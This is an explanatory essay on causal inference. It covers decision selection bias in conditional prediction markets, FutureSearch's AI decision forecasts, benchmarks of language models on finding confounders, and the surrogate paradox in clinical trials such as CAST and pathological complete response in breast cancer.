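Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both games produce badly biased prices. He calls the problem "decision selection bias" and has discussed it since 1999. His early slides, *Conditional Markets*, list it as a potential problem. He argues that it arises only when traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone makes the decision. He advises avoiding that order by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the decision time shortly beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. In the second coin game, the contract for flipping B *now* would then cost 59 cents.

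This remedy would also work for the training pause, at least in the simple model above. In a market that closes just before Congress votes, traders already know whether there has been a shock. Whether or not there is a pause, they would put the chance of a disaster at 90% if there has been a shock and 6% if there hasn't. The remedy would work only if members of Congress knew nothing important that traders don't. A policymaker who wants an answer months ahead, as in FutureSearch's example, would still get a biased one.

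The Manifold newsletter takes a position close to Hanson's. It accepts that the coin market fails but compares this to gerrymandering, a problem that careful design can reduce. It argues that the failure depends on three artificial conditions: traders know the exact odds, the truth comes out before the market closes, and the market resolves itself. Only a weaker form of the second condition is necessary. B's price would still be too high if traders had only a rough guess of its odds, and in Anders_H's example voters make the decision themselves. The truth doesn't have to come out publicly either, because it's enough for a trader to expect that others know more about B and will move its price.

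The newsletter also describes a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors in which a Manifold market chose the moves and won 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is hardly evidence either way.

### Randomising the decision

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* replies to Dynomight with a way to make the markets causal. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken.) The decision-maker chooses at random 0.1% of the time, and the bets count. The other 99.9% of the time, the exchange refunds everyone and the decision-maker can use the prices to decide. Traders win or lose money only when the decision is random, so they have no reason to consider what else the decision might reveal. Dynomight had suggested essentially the same scheme in 2022, with a 20-sided die.

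The logic is sound, and it is the same as that of a randomised trial. The reply also claims that ordinary markets already do this to some extent, because people and institutions sometimes act randomly. But a little randomness is enough only if the bets count solely in the random cases. Suppose the bets count every time, and there is a 1% chance that Congress decides about the pause by tossing a coin and otherwise behaves as in the first model. The probability of a disaster given a pause falls from 62% to 49%, still far above the 8.8% that a pause would actually lead to. With a 0.1% chance of a coin toss, it falls only to 61%.

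Commenters objected to that version on practical grounds. A trader may not spend an hour on research for a 0.1% chance of earning anything. The post's solution is to make the stakes 1,000 times larger. An organiser who wants to spend $10,000 attracting traders would offer $10 million, payable only if the bets count, and an insurer could cover this for slightly more than $10,000. One commenter suggested that the organiser run 1,000 markets and randomly pick one to count, so the same money could back all of them. Others worried that someone could manipulate prices cheaply, since manipulators would nearly always get their money back. If honest traders also bet 1,000 times as much, the expected cost of manipulation is the same as before, but they would need access to that much money or insurance.

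More basically, the decision-maker has to agree to randomise. One commenter wanted to know what would happen if Apple sued him, but Apple has no reason to make that choice at random. A market on the training pause would need Congress to agree to let chance decide, one time in a thousand, whether to halt frontier AI training. The scheme also can't cover actions that might fail. Someone can randomise whether they *try* to write the world's most popular fan fiction, but not whether they succeed.

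Both sides agree that an ordinary conditional price is an estimate of P(outcome | decision). They disagree about how often this differs much from the effect of the decision, and how hard the difference is to fix. Hanson's advice is good for an organisation that is about to make a decision and can share what it knows with traders. It doesn't help with forecasts made well in advance about what somebody else may decide, and people often ask AI systems for such forecasts.

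### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

A trader who prices in only the causal effect will lose money if the bets pay out on the conditional probability, but an AI forecaster can answer the causal question if asked. FutureSearch tries to do this with what it calls *decision forecasts*, which rest on four assumptions.

1. **Someone specific is deciding.** With a committee or a legislature, the forecaster starts to reason about what would make its members agree, such as a shock.
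2. **The decider supplies the context.** Otherwise the forecaster may know too little to be useful.
3. **The decision is soon.** If it is a long way off, the forecaster has to imagine how the world will change first.
4. **The decision is hard to undo.** If it isn't, "no pause this month" might just mean a pause next month.

Much of this resembles Hanson's advice. A decision made soon leaves less time for new information to influence it. If the decider shares the context, the forecaster has some of the knowledge that an insider would bring to a market, so the choice itself reveals less. The fourth assumption instead keeps the alternatives distinct.

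The method is to prompt the forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and account for other people's reactions, such as a grant attracting further donors. It uses no causal diagram or formal adjustment for confounders.

FutureSearch's main example is grants. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a FutureSearch employee writes that "my donation itself is evidence that the project will succeed", because the donor wouldn't have funded a project that looked likely to fail. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* gives forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals at three levels of funding. One outcome was that 250 parliamentarians from certain countries would be publicly listed as supporters of the campaign group ControlAI by the end of 2028. The forecast was 39% with no grant, 54% with $250,000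 and 70% with $1 million. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, full funding raised the forecast probability of its outcome only from 78% to 81%.

Nobody can tell yet whether these estimates of effects are accurate. FutureSearch says it has tested its forecaster on thousands of other questions and that it outperforms leading off-the-shelf agents. That is some evidence that it can predict what will happen, but a forecaster can predict outcomes well and still overestimate a grant's effect on them. The grant questions won't resolve until the end of 2028. Even then, each project will have received only one level of funding, so nobody will observe what would have happened at the other two. To test the predicted effects, someone would need to fund a random subset of a large group of similar projects and compare their results with those of the rest.

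The company also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three of the proposals. Claude's probabilities without a grant were 25%, 55% and 28%, compared with FutureSearch's 21%, 39% and 11%. Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, but for another project it found favourable evidence missed by FutureSearch's forecaster. This comparison doesn't test the causal method either, because both systems received the same decision framing.

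FutureSearch writes that decision forecasts appear to work as well as advice from a great human forecaster, a judgement based on reading the forecaster's reasoning. The company has an interest in the answer, which the employee who described the grant forecasts for donors disclosed. FutureSearch also admits that it didn't fix the training-pause example, which fails at least the first assumption because a legislature is not a single decider. Yet its documentation, *Forecast a Decision*, recommends decision forecasts whenever somebody decides the condition, including "a regulator or a government".

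The same page lets customers replace the default assumptions, for example by stating that no other funder will step in if they decline. This is useful, but it changes the quantity being estimated, because a grant can have a much smaller effect if other donors would otherwise have filled the gap.

### Can language models find confounding in data?

Opus 5 identified the shock from general knowledge. Finding a confounder in a dataset is a different task, and Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested ten language models on it. Their benchmark, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets with known causal effects. In one dataset, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. (This reversal is known as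 Simpson's paradox.)

The models either answered directly from the raw data or wrote code to analyse it first. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers against a rubric. Three statistics PhD students also graded 150 of the answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

In the category that covers confounding, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 41% when answering directly and 62% with code. GPT-4.1 rose from 17% to 47%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 19% to 33%. Some weaker models did worse with code, often because the code failed to run. Half of this category is about selection bias, where an association appears because of how people came to be included in the data, so the scores don't measure confounding alone.

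The models did much worse when the questions gave fewer hints. The easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it. The hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all the topics, o4-mini's score fell from 57% on the easiest questions to 33% on the hardest with code, and from 61% to 18% without it. Some of the drop may come from the rubric, which gives points for explaining the pitfall, since a model is more likely to do that when the question mentions it. Still, someone who asks an AI system about a drug or a policy is unlikely to name the confounder.

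Du and colleagues also tested whether a product's name would override the data in models' judgments. They gave three models data showing that a drink was either good or bad for health, and called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful every time, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, as it would have been without any data.

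In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in October 2026 and let them run experiments. In the main test, output has dropped in a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a data centre, and an AI agent has to find a fix. It has about 25 controls to choose from and can make 15 requests for data. With each request, it can either measure the system as it is or change some controls and see what happens. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing how real greenhouses work is little help.

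A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix found by the researchers' search. In one type of problem, something that merely correlates with output looks like its cause. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each found a working fix 61% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 53% of the time. In a harder type, the correlation has the wrong sign, so the agent has to move a control in the direction associated with worse results in the raw data. For example, a pause that helps but mostly follows shocks would be associated with worse results. Astra found a working fix for this type 56% of the time, Sol 39% and Opus 38%. The GPT figures come from only six simulated systems of each type, with three runs on each, so small differences between the models mean little.

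The agents also had to explain what had gone wrong. Across all nine problem types, Astra gave both a working fix and a good enough explanation 43% of the time, compared with 32% for Sol and 17% for Opus. Several of the twelve models almost never did both.

A simple script found fixes nearly as often as the best agent, Astra (51% of the time, against 53%). The script ranks the controls by their correlation with output and then tests them. It works well because it uses the correlations only to decide what to test first. The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents, since the script keeps all its data, while an agent sees only its latest result and its own notes unless it writes code to look at the earlier data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra its full history, it both fixed and explained the problem 56% of the time, up from 41% in its first run.

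Many models did far better when the question already specified what to compare. In a second set of tasks, Chen and colleagues asked questions such as whether one variable has a causal effect on another, and again let the agents collect data. Nine of the 17 models tested here got at least 96% right with some version of the agent software. The ranking was quite different than in the first set, and Astra got only 62% with one version. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% on these questions, but in the repair tasks it found and explained a working fix less than 4% of the time.

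## The surrogate paradox

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. In the 1980s, regulators licensed drugs because the drugs suppressed irregular beats, although nobody knew whether this prevented deaths. The drugs turned out to increase mortality, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) uses them to illustrate how dangerous a surrogate can be.

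The evidence came from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, according to a trial record published by Veeva, a clinical research software company. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an unusual first stage, in which doctors openly gave the drugs to patients who had at least six extra heartbeats per hour, with mild symptoms or none, to find out whether any of the three suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only those patients were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

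So the surrogate had already improved in every patient in the comparison. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, these patients should have benefited.

The organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heartbeats killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. The organisers continued the trial with moricizine until August 1991, then stopped that part too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

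A doctor who saw the extra beats disappear had good reason to think the treatment was working. If the patient then died, the heart disease was an obvious explanation. Researchers needed a randomised comparison group to show that the drugs had caused many of the deaths.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have extended CAST's result too far, to people with quite different heart conditions. The trial enrolled only patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and its investigators wrote in 1989 that they didn't know whether the result applied to anyone else.

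### Defining the paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined this pattern as a "surrogate paradox". Let A be 1 for people who get a treatment and 0 for people who don't. S is the surrogate and Y is the outcome, and higher values of both are better. In CAST, S would be the suppression of extra beats and Y would be survival. The 1 and 0 in S(1), S(0), Y(1) and Y(0) again mean with and without the treatment. There is a surrogate paradox when all of the following are true:

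- The treatment improves the surrogate on average: E[S(1)] > E[S(0)].
- A better surrogate goes with a better outcome.
- The treatment makes the outcome worse on average: E[Y(1)] < E[Y(0)].

This looks paradoxical because it's natural to chain causes and correlations together as if multiplying signs, so that two positives must give a positive.

Definitions differ on what "goes with" means. Chen, Geng and Jia require S to have a positive *effect* on Y. Others, including *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), require only a positive *association*. The wider definition is more useful in practice because analysts often have only an association. CAST fits it, because patients with more extra beats were known to die more often. CAST also fits the narrower definition only if extra beats cause deaths, rather than merely being a sign of a damaged heart. The trial can't settle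 this, because the drugs it used to suppress the beats may have had other effects.

### Three criteria for a good surrogate

Statisticians have proposed several definitions of a good surrogate. The most influential is from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, published in the same year that CAST stopped two of its drugs. Prentice wanted a test for any effect of the treatment on S to be a valid test for any effect on Y as well. This essentially requires that, once we know S, the treatment tells us nothing more about Y:

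P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

S must also provide some information about Y. (Prentice's own version uses death rates over time and the whole history of the surrogate.) Athey and colleagues' surrogacy assumption adds background characteristics to the same idea.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding the criterion is. If researchers want to use diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths, their definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. It must also be narrow enough that, among women with the diagnosis, those who had screening die at the same rate as those who didn't. If the definition includes many early tumours, screening may improve survival after diagnosis, in which case the criterion fails.

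Whether a measure is a good surrogate also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, how much people smoke could be a surrogate for lung cancer when researchers compare educational programmes, but not when they compare drugs for preventing cancer.

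One weakness of Prentice's criterion is that it compares different people. Patients with a good surrogate value *on* a drug may be sicker than patients who reach the same value without it. In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed the *principal surrogate*, which avoids this by considering only people whose surrogate the treatment wouldn't change. Among them, the treatment must not change the distribution of outcomes either:

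P(Y(1) | S(1) = S(0) = s) = P(Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = s), for every value s.

In 2004, Steffen Lauritzen proposed the *strong surrogate*, a surrogate through which the treatment has its entire effect on the outcome. If Y(a, s) is the outcome when someone sets the treatment to a and the surrogate to s, then Y(a, s) depends only on s. In a causal diagram, arrows go from the treatment A to the surrogate S and from S to the outcome Y, but not directly from A to Y. S and Y may still have a common cause. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) points out that every strong surrogate is also a principal surrogate.

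None of these criteria rules out the paradox. Suppose a drug affects survival only by changing a blood count. Patients live for 2 months with a count of 0, 10 months with a count of 1 and 12 months with a count of 3. Without the drug, everyone has a count of 1. The drug raises it to 3 in half of patients and lowers it to 0 in the other half. The average count rises from 1 to 1.5, but average survival falls from 10 months to 7.

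In this example, the blood count completely determines survival, so once the count is known, knowing who got the drug doesn't help predict survival (Prentice's criterion). The drug affects survival only through the count (the strong criterion), and it never changes a person's survival without changing their count (the principal criterion). These criteria restrict how a treatment can affect the outcome, but they still allow it to improve the surrogate in some people and worsen it in others. They also don't require a gain in the surrogate to affect the outcome as much as an equal loss.

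With a yes-or-no surrogate, this particular failure can't happen. If a randomised trial satisfies Prentice's criterion and people with S do better than people without it, then

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = (average Y with S − average Y without S) × (increase in the share of people with S),

and both factors are positive. The other two criteria can fail even with a yes-or-no surrogate.

The criteria are also hard to verify. As MacCormick and colleagues explain, researchers can reject a surrogate if they find that the treatment still helps predict the outcome once S is known, but failing to find this doesn't prove the surrogate is good, since the study may have been too small. For a principal surrogate, researchers would need to know which people's surrogate values the treatment leaves unchanged, but they never see the same person both with and without the treatment.

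### How a reversal can happen

VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, showed in 2013 that the surrogate paradox can occur only if at least one of these is true: the treatment harms the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome share a cause, or the treatment lowers the surrogate in some people.

If none of these is true, the surrogate's association with the outcome reflects its effect, the treatment works only through the surrogate, and nobody's surrogate gets worse, so the expected outcome can only improve or stay the same. This assumes that a higher value of the surrogate is better over its whole range. If lowering blood pressure helps up to a point and then becomes dangerous, a drug could push everyone past that point and do harm, even though lower blood pressure is better on the whole.

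The easiest cause to picture is a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, separate from its effect through the surrogate. Suppose a drug improves a marker of heart health by one unit, and each unit adds 3 points on a health scale. The drug also makes blood more likely to clot, which subtracts 5 points. Among both those who take the drug and those who don't, patients with a better marker are healthier, but the drug makes the average patient 2 points worse off.

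Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin after the menopause may be a real case of the surrogate paradox. It lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so doctors long assumed that the therapy would protect the heart. A randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, presume that the harm came through another mechanism, such as clotting.

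Confounding can produce a reversal with no direct effect at all. Suppose half of the people who apply to a job-training programme are highly motivated (U = 1) and the other half aren't (U = 0). S is 1 if someone has a job after three months, and later earnings, in thousands of dollars a year relative to some baseline, are

Y = 6U − 2S.

An early job lowers later earnings here, perhaps because people take the first job they find and stop looking for a better one. Without the programme, 80% of the motivated people have an early job and so do 20% of the others. For 100 people, that gives:

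| | Early job | No early job |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 40 people, Y = 4 | 10 people, Y = 6 |
| Less motivated | 10 people, Y = −2 | 40 people, Y = 0 |
| **Average Y** | **2.8** | **1.2** |

People with early jobs earn $1,600 a year more than people without them. But if the programme finds everyone an early job, early employment rises from 50% to 100% and average Y falls from 2 to 1. An analyst who could measure motivation would see the problem, because people with early jobs earn less within each row of the table. Under Chen, Geng and Jia's definition, this isn't a surrogate paradox, because the *effect* of S on Y is negative. But someone who had only the employment and earnings records would make the same mistake whether or not the case met that definition.

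When effects differ between people, a programme can raise the surrogate but lower the outcome, even if the surrogate is good for everyone. Suppose another programme gets early jobs for the 60% of its participants who wouldn't otherwise have had them, and these jobs raise their later earnings by $1,000 a year. The other 40% would have found early jobs on their own, which would have raised their later earnings by $2,000 a year, but they miss out because they are in class. Early employment rises from 40% to 60%, but the average gain from early jobs falls from $800 a year (40% of $2,000) to $600 (60% of $1,000).

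This programme affects earnings only through early jobs, so early employment is a strong surrogate and therefore a principal one. An early job helps every participant, but the programme still lowers average earnings because it takes early jobs away from the people who benefit most from them. There is also some confounding, since the type of person affects both whether they find a job and how much the job is worth to them. The blood-count example has the same third cause without any confounding.

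MacCormick and colleagues turn VanderWeele's result into questions for researchers. They word the last one a little differently, asking whether the treatment might affect the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome. If the answer to every question is "probably not", researchers can be more confident in the surrogate. A "yes" doesn't prove that the surrogate is bad. A direct effect, for example, might be too small to matter or even beneficial.

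In CAST, confounding alone can't explain the deaths. If the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart and the drugs did nothing except suppress them, about as many patients would have died on the drugs as on placebo. Uneven suppression isn't a natural explanation either, because the organisers had checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient. This suggests the drugs harmed the heart in some other way. The deaths from irregular heartbeats fit that explanation, but the investigators wrote in 1991 that they still didn't know the mechanism.

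### What a trial can check

In the drug example and both job-training examples, people with the same surrogate value do worse on average if they had the treatment. With the clotting drug, they are 5 points worse off. In the confounding example, people with early jobs earn an average of 2.8 without the programme and 1 with it, because the programme's jobs also go to less motivated people. In the example of uneven effects, an early job is worth $2,000 to those who have one without the programme and $1,000 to those who have one with it.

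*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* gives a set of conditions, taken from a 2024 paper by Parast and colleagues, that rules out this pattern and so rules out the paradox. For every value of s and y:

1. People with a better surrogate have better outcomes, both with and without the treatment: P(Y(a) > y | S(a) = s) increases with s.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards: P(S(1) > s) ≥ P(S(0) > s).
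3. At the same surrogate value, people do at least as well with the treatment as without it: P(Y(1) > y | S(1) = s) ≥ P(Y(0) > y | S(0) = s).

These conditions are enough to prevent average outcomes from falling because the treatment's effect can be split into two steps, neither of which can lower them. The first step improves the untreated group's surrogate values as much as the treatment would, which can't lower average outcomes under the first two conditions. The second step replaces the untreated group's outcomes at each surrogate value with the treated group's, which can't lower them under the third. The blood-count example satisfies the third condition but breaks the second, because everyone has a count above 0 without the drug and only half of patients do with it.

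These conditions, unlike the principal criterion, compare groups of people that a randomised trial can observe. They are sufficient but not necessary, so a treatment can violate one and still be beneficial. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) mentions a 2020 paper by Yin and colleagues with testable conditions that are sufficient and almost necessary.

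A trial can test the third condition only if it measures Y, which people use a surrogate to avoid doing. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which one study has measured both S and Y and a new one has measured only S. Researchers can use the new study to check whether the treatment raises the surrogate, but evidence for the other conditions has to come from the old study. If the new treatment has a side effect that the old one lacked, the old study can't be used to detect it. Statisticians are working on ways to measure that risk.

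The conditions concern averages and distributions over a group, so some people can still be worse off. Ma and colleagues call this the *individual surrogate paradox*. They construct an example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and Prentice's criterion holds. The treatment raises the share of people with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, but 23.5% of people have a bad outcome because of it and slightly more have a good outcome because of it. They illustrate the paradox with warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a certain heart-rhythm disorder but causes dangerous bleeding in some of them.

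Of the criteria that Ma and colleagues examined, only a strong surrogate with two values limits this kind of harm without further assumptions. If the treatment takes the surrogate S away from at most 5% of people, and having S is bad for at most 10%, then the treatment harms at most 15%. The limit does not hold for surrogates with three or more values, because moving from low to medium might harm some people and moving from medium to high might harm others.

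### Why perfect correlation is not enough

Baker and Kramer showed that these problems can arise even when the surrogate S and the outcome Y are perfectly correlated among the treated and among the untreated.

When the correlation is perfect within each group, each group's points lie on a straight line, but the two groups can have different lines. Suppose S is the level of some harmful substance and Y is the amount of damage, so lower is better for both. In the control group Y = S, and in the treated group Y = 2S. If the average S is 10 in the control group and 8 in the treated group, the treatment lowers S by a fifth but raises average damage from 10 to 16. A researcher who has measured only S sees only the drop from 10 to 8. Knowing that the correlation is perfect doesn't help, because a correlation doesn't measure how steep the line is. The lines can also be parallel but at different heights,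 as they would be for the clotting drug if health depended only on the marker and the drug.

The lines can easily differ if the surrogate groups together things that aren't equally dangerous. Baker and Kramer's main example is adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Suppose 40 out of 100 untreated people have adenomas. Ten of the 40 have dangerous ones, and four of those ten get cancer. The other 30 have harmless ones.

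A drug that prevents half of the harmless adenomas and none of the dangerous ones would reduce the number of people with adenomas from 40 to 25, but the expected number of cancers would stay at 4. If the drug also gave two more people dangerous adenomas, 27 people would have adenomas, about a third fewer than without the drug, but the expected number of cancers would rise to 4.8. This could happen even if every bowel cancer started as an adenoma. Baker and Kramer therefore disagreed with a suggestion that trials in which aspirin reduced adenomas might make a compelling case that it prevents bowel cancer.

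A trial of finasteride, a drug that researchers hoped would prevent prostate cancer, provides evidence that treatments can change the mix of low-grade and high-grade cancers. Fewer men on finasteride than on placebo got prostate cancer, but more of them got high-grade cancer, which is more likely to kill. A count of all prostate cancers could therefore be a poor guide to the number of deaths from the disease, although these results don't show that finasteride increased those deaths.

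Baker and Kramer describe two ways to get the right answer. If both groups have the same line, which is what Prentice's criterion amounts to here, a lower S always means a lower Y. Otherwise, researchers have to predict each group's line from earlier studies. This is hard because those studies tested different treatments, which are likely to give different lines, and it is especially risky for a new class of drug. Cholesterol gave the wrong answer for hormone therapy, even though it had looked like a well-established surrogate because statins lower it and prevent heart attacks.

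### Individual-level and trial-level surrogacy

If correlation among patients isn't enough, researchers can look at correlation among trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes individual-level from trial-level surrogacy. *Individual-level surrogacy* means that patients who do better on the surrogate tend to have a better outcome, and any group of patients can provide evidence of it. *Trial-level surrogacy* means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate tend to have a larger effect on the outcome. To test this, researchers need several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

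Breast cancer is a good example of how far apart the two can be. Patients often have drug treatment before surgery, and in some the surgeon then finds no invasive cancer left in the breast or nearby lymph nodes. Doctors call this a *pathological complete response* (pCR). They can assess it within months, while differences in survival take years to appear.

Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer*, combined data on 11,955 patients from 12 trials. Patients with a pathological complete response (pCR) died at 36% of the rate of other patients and had relapses and other serious setbacks at about half the rate. For an individual patient, a pCR therefore indicates a much better prognosis.

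The researchers then compared treatments with one another, using the 9,440 patients for whom this was possible. For each comparison, they estimated the treatment's effect on pCR and its effect on survival. R² measures how much of the variation in the survival effects can be explained by a straight-line relation with the pCR effects, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It was 0.24 for overall survival (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.70) and 0.03 for event-free survival (0 to 0.25), which also counts relapses and similar setbacks. A treatment's effect on the pCR rate was therefore of little use for predicting how much it would help patients in the long run.

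Buyse and colleagues recount that the finding was controversial. Critics objected that the analysis included only 12 trials, that the treatments were very different and that several types of breast cancer were mixed together. These objections are reasonable, and the wide interval for overall survival is compatible with a fairly strong relation. But later analyses with more data give similar results. *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint* (2021) covers 54 trials with 32,611 patients and reports an R² of 0.08 for overall survival (interval 0 to 0.22). *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials* (Conforti and Loibl, 2025) uses individual data on 12,247 patients from 11 trials and reports an R² of 0.07, but with a wide interval (0 to 0.48).

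Mixing types of cancer doesn't seem to explain the result either. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, summarises a study by Squifflet and colleagues of 3,980 patients, all with HER2-positive cancer, a type for which there are targeted drugs. Patients with a pCR died at about a third the rate of the others, but the trial-level R² for overall survival was 0.02, with an interval from 0 to 0.17. These analyses probably share some trials, so they aren't fully independent.

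The 2021 analysis also estimated that a treatment would have to multiply the pCR rate by 5.19 before one could confidently predict any effect on disease-free survival. About 18% of Cortazar and colleagues' patients had a pCR, so starting from that rate, a new treatment would have to produce one in more than 90% of patients. The researchers couldn't find any such threshold for overall survival.

Buyse and colleagues describe this as a less extreme relative of the surrogate paradox and give three explanations. It isn't the paradox itself, because treatments that raised the pCR rate didn't generally shorten lives. Two of the explanations, direct effects and confounding, are also on VanderWeele's list. A direct effect may be toxicity that eventually kills some patients. Confounding may arise if patients with less dangerous cancers are more likely both to have a pCR and to survive, whatever treatment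 they get.

The remaining explanation, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important, is that doctors react to the surrogate. Suppose 90% of patients with a pCR survive for ten years, compared with 70% of those without one, and the pCR causes the whole difference. A drug that raises the pCR rate from 20% to 40% would then raise survival from 74% to 78%. Now suppose doctors give patients without a pCR a stronger treatment after surgery, and 85% of them survive. The same drug would raise survival only from 86% to 87%. A pCR still predicts and causes better survival, but most of the drug's advantage is gone because patients without a pCR get the stronger treatment.

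Trial-level effects are also hard to detect. In the same example, even without the stronger treatment, a 20-point difference between patients becomes a 4-point difference between treatments, because the drug changes the response of only one patient in five. A trial with a few hundred patients could easily miss that. Cortazar and colleagues adjusted their R² for this kind of random error, but with so few trials they couldn't remove the uncertainty.

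The US Food and Drug Administration accepts pathological complete response (pCR) as a basis for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues find this ambiguous, because nobody has shown that a treatment's effect on pCR predicts its effect on long-term outcomes. They still consider it clinically defensible, because a pCR helps doctors decide how to treat a patient next. Even for that purpose, they want randomised trials to test whether changing treatment according to the response helps.

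Some surrogates do well at both the patient and trial levels. Buyse and colleagues' example is disease-free survival (the time until a patient's cancer returns or the patient dies) in patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer who get targeted drugs after surgery. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 among patients, and the trial-level R² was 0.85, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.00, after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. Disease-free survival is a less ambitious choice than pCR, because it already includes deaths and takes years to measure. It could still save a lot of time, because it takes about six years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

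A high trial-level R² can be useful even if nobody knows why the surrogate works, because it directly measures how well treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the outcome. But it depends on the treatments in those trials and the care patients received afterwards. In advanced bowel cancer, effects on the time until the disease got worse once predicted effects on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. Patients whose disease got worse then had few other drugs to try. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46.

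## Predicting long-run effects from short-run measurements

A city with a new job-training programme is unlikely to have the long trials needed to measure trial-level surrogacy. It may have one experiment with a few months of data, plus older records that link people's early results to their later ones. The *surrogate index* of Athey and colleagues combines the experiment with the older records.

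### How the index works

The first step is to learn from the old records how early results relate to later earnings. Suppose the city looks at two early results: whether someone had a job after three months and whether they had gained a vocational qualification. In the old records, average fifth-year earnings are:

| | No qualification | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| **No job** | $12,000 | $18,000 |
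| **Job** | $20,000 | $26,000 |

The city then uses the average for each person's early results as its prediction for that person in the new experiment. The prediction for someone with a qualification but no job is $18,000. This prediction is the person's surrogate index.

Finally, the city compares the average index in the two groups. In the programme group, 50% have a job and 40% have a qualification, which gives an average of $18,400. In the control group, 60% have a job and 10% have a qualification, which gives an average of $17,400. The city therefore estimates that the programme will raise fifth-year earnings by $1,000.

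Because a job adds $8,000 in both columns and a qualification adds $6,000 in both rows, the city can simply multiply the programme's effect on each early result by what that result is worth and add the products: −0.10 × $8,000 + 0.30 × $6,000 = $1,000. Using employment alone, the city would have estimated a loss of $800, because the programme keeps people in class when they could be working. The index also counts the qualifications they gain.

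In general, let A be 1 for people in the programme and 0 for the control group, S the early results, Y the long-run outcome and X background characteristics such as age and past earnings. The old records provide

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

and in a randomised experiment the estimated effect is

E[μ(S, X) | A = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | A = 0].

If the chance of getting a place depended on X, the city would compare people with the same X and then average the differences.

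### What the three assumptions rule out

The estimate equals the true effect if unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability all hold. Randomisation ensures unconfoundedness, but surrogacy and comparability are harder to defend.

*Surrogacy* fails if people with the same early results go on to earn different amounts with and without the programme. Suppose the programme also teaches skills that raise each participant's later earnings by $1,500 but don't affect early jobs or qualifications. The true effect is then $2,500, but the index still gives $1,000. Measuring more early results can help. In one of Athey and colleagues' examples, a company judges adverts by clicks, which works until an advert uses clickbait. If the company also measures how long visitors stay on the website, it is more likely to notice that the people who clicked aren't interested in the product.

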